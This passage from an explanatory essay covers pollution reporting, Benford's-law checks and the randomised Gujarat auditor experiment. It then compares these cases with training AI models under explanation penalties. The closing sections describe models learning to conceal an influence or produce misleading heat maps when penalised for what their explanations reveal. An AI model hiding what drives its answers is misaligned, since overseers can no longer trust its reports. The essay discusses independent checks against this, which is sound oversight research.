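De Marchi and Hamilton also used a statistical test that needs no monitor beside each factory. In many collections of measurements, small first digits are more common than large ones. According to Benford's law, the share of numbers that begin with the digit d is

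P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Under Benford's law, about 30% of figures should begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. If the monitored concentrations of a chemical follow this pattern, the reported releases should too. An unusual pattern suggests that some reported figures are inaccurate, but it can't show what the true emissions were or which factories got them wrong.

The EPA, the American environmental agency, checks the inventory by contacting facilities such as those with the largest releases or the largest changes since the previous year. These checks should catch many typing errors but are less likely to catch a small factory that understates its releases by the same proportion every year.

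Mistakes can also make a company look worse than it is. ProPublica describes inventory figures that seemed to reveal dangerous emissions the authorities had ignored, but that turned out to be false.

### Paying auditors to report the truth

In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers were able to change the reporting system and then measure the pollution. Factories with a high potential to pollute had to choose and pay a private auditor, who visited three times a year and sent readings to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that factories paid about $480 on average for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost about $800. Some auditors probably did not take all the readings they reported.

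The researchers worked with the regulator to divide 473 factories at random into two groups. One group kept the old system. For the other, they made four changes:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee of about $900 from a central fund.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
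- In the second year, they paid auditors between $700 and $1,050, depending on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

Near the end of the second year, engineers also repeated readings at factories under the old system. For particulates, a form of air pollution, auditors had reported 7% of readings above the legal limit, while the engineers found 59% above it. The auditors had reported 73% of readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings.

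The table gives the results for all pollutants. The last two rows come from a separate survey about six months after the final audits.

| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |
| Average understatement by auditors, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Pollution relative to the average repeated reading, in standard deviations | +0.08 | −0.14 |
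| Readings truly within the limit | 57% | 60% |

A standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary. Auditors who worked under both systems also reported more factory pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from recruiting more honest auditors.

Actual pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because of cleaner waste water. The survey is an independent check because it played no part in the audits or the auditors' pay. The estimate depends on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group, and shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers limit the influence of the highest readings. Duflo and colleagues argue that those readings were genuine, since the factories had a history of violations.

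Pollution fell under the new system, but over the two years its auditors reported 0.10 standard deviations more pollution than those under the old one. Anyone who judged the reform by the reports alone would have concluded that it had increased pollution.

The share of readings truly within the limit hardly changed, because nearly all the reduction came from the worst polluters, which the regulator penalised more heavily. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in over 70% of cases where readings were more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where they were less than 1.5 times the limit.

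The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show which of them mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but this comparison was over time rather than randomised. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineers might eventually collude with the auditors.

### When reporting changed conduct

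A factory above the legal limit has three main choices. It can clean up at a cost of A, report truthfully and accept a penalty of P, or arrange a false report. If a false report costs F to arrange, and there is a probability q that someone detects it and imposes a sanction S, its expected cost is F + qS. Cleaning up is the cheapest choice only if

A < P and A < F + qS

The table applies this to three factories, using invented costs. The new audits raise the cost of a false report from 10 to 90, because q is now 0.2 and S is 400.

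| Factory | Clean up | Report truthfully | Report falsely | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very dirty, old audits | 50 | 200 | 10 | Report falsely |
| Very dirty, new audits | 50 | 200 | 90 | Clean up |
| Slightly above the limit, new audits | 50 | 15 | 90 | Report truthfully and keep polluting |

This matches the results in Gujarat, where reports became more truthful in general but mainly the dirtiest factories cleaned up.

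The first condition for a real response is that someone acts on the report. In Gujarat this was the regulator. For the mines it was probably investors, and *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure* attributes the British reductions to pressure from investors, competitors and other interested groups. The penalty P therefore does not have to be a fine.

Falsifying results must also be harder or more expensive than improving them. Mine owners would have struggled to hide citations that the government had already published, and British companies' sites already had verified emissions figures. But under Gujarat's old system, false reports were cheaper than honest ones.

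Deterring false reports and showing real improvement both require a measure from outside the report. Without repeated readings, q in the formula is close to zero, and researchers can't tell whether a factory has become cleaner or its auditor more lenient. The Toxics Release Inventory has no such measure for each facility, so it is much harder to tell how much of the reported improvement was real.

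Downar and colleagues cite further conditions from a review by Hombach and Sellhorn. The reporting standard must be precise, and managers must have the freedom and the motivation to improve the outcome. This may be why companies with many sites in different countries and industries reduced their emissions less.

These conditions fit the four cases, but the cases are too few and too different to show that all the conditions are necessary. Only Gujarat had a randomised comparison, and there the researchers changed the consequences of falsifying and the outside measure together.

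Tax research suggests how large a reporting response can be. *How Do Firms Respond to Corporate Taxes?* estimates that private American firms reduce their taxable income by 9.1% when their expected marginal tax rate rises by 10%. About 3.0 points come from changing the scale of the business and 6.0 from tax adjustments, such as changing when they record revenue and costs. Lester and Olbert review research on changes in real business activity, while *30 Years of Research on International Tax Planning* focuses on how companies structure and price transactions between their own subsidiaries. The tax estimates can't predict the balance between real and reporting changes under a law that only requires disclosure, because a tax changes what a company owes.

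### Where the comparison with models holds and where it fails

An attribution penalty resembles Gujarat's old audits. Auditors kept clients by reporting figures below the limit, and a classifier gets a low penalty by producing a heat map that avoids the metal marker. Neither incentive depends on whether the report is accurate. Cheah and colleagues rewarded a language model for mentioning an inserted opinion only when the opinion had changed the answer, which is closer to the auditors' accuracy bonus.

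The factories became cleaner partly because of that bonus and partly because the regulator also punished pollution. Developers who want a model to stop following the opinion likewise need a separate penalty for being swayed. If a model loses reward for what its own explanation reveals, it gains by concealing the influence, just as a factory would if it audited itself. Li and colleagues train a copy of the model to describe the unchanged original, which is more like hiring an independent auditor.

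Managers and models also respond to incentives through different processes. A manager can read a new law, predict what investors will do and change course before anyone has reacted. Training changes a model's weights only through rewards and losses that the algorithm has calculated, and its many small steps can lead to a misleading heat map even where a real repair was possible. The difference is smaller for language models that can reason about how someone will grade their answers.

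This difference affects how well spot checks work. In the new system, engineers repeated 20% of readings, which influenced auditors at every factory because none of them knew which readings would be repeated. Spot checks on a model work if what it learns from the checked examples carries over to the rest. That is likely when the unchecked examples are of the same kind, such as more questions with a teacher's opinion in the prompt. It is much less certain for unchecked kinds of influence, and Cheah and colleagues found little transfer between inserted words and opinions. Nobody has a complete list of the shortcuts a model might use, whereas the Gujarat engineers had a fixed list of pollutants to measure.

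Testing a model for a shortcut the developer has thought of is far easier than testing a company. Engineers in Gujarat had to return days after the auditor, when the factory might have been burning different fuel, whereas a developer can rerun the same model on the same X-ray with only the marker removed. Downar and colleagues had to use foreign companies to estimate what British ones would have done without the law, but a developer can keep the original model, train one copy with the explanation penalty and another without it, and repeat the comparison from several random starts.

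The effects may also last for different lengths of time. A company can go back to its old practices when readers lose interest, as may have happened with the British emissions. A model's weights stay the same once training ends, so a repair lasts until somebody trains the model again, although the repair may fail on new kinds of input.
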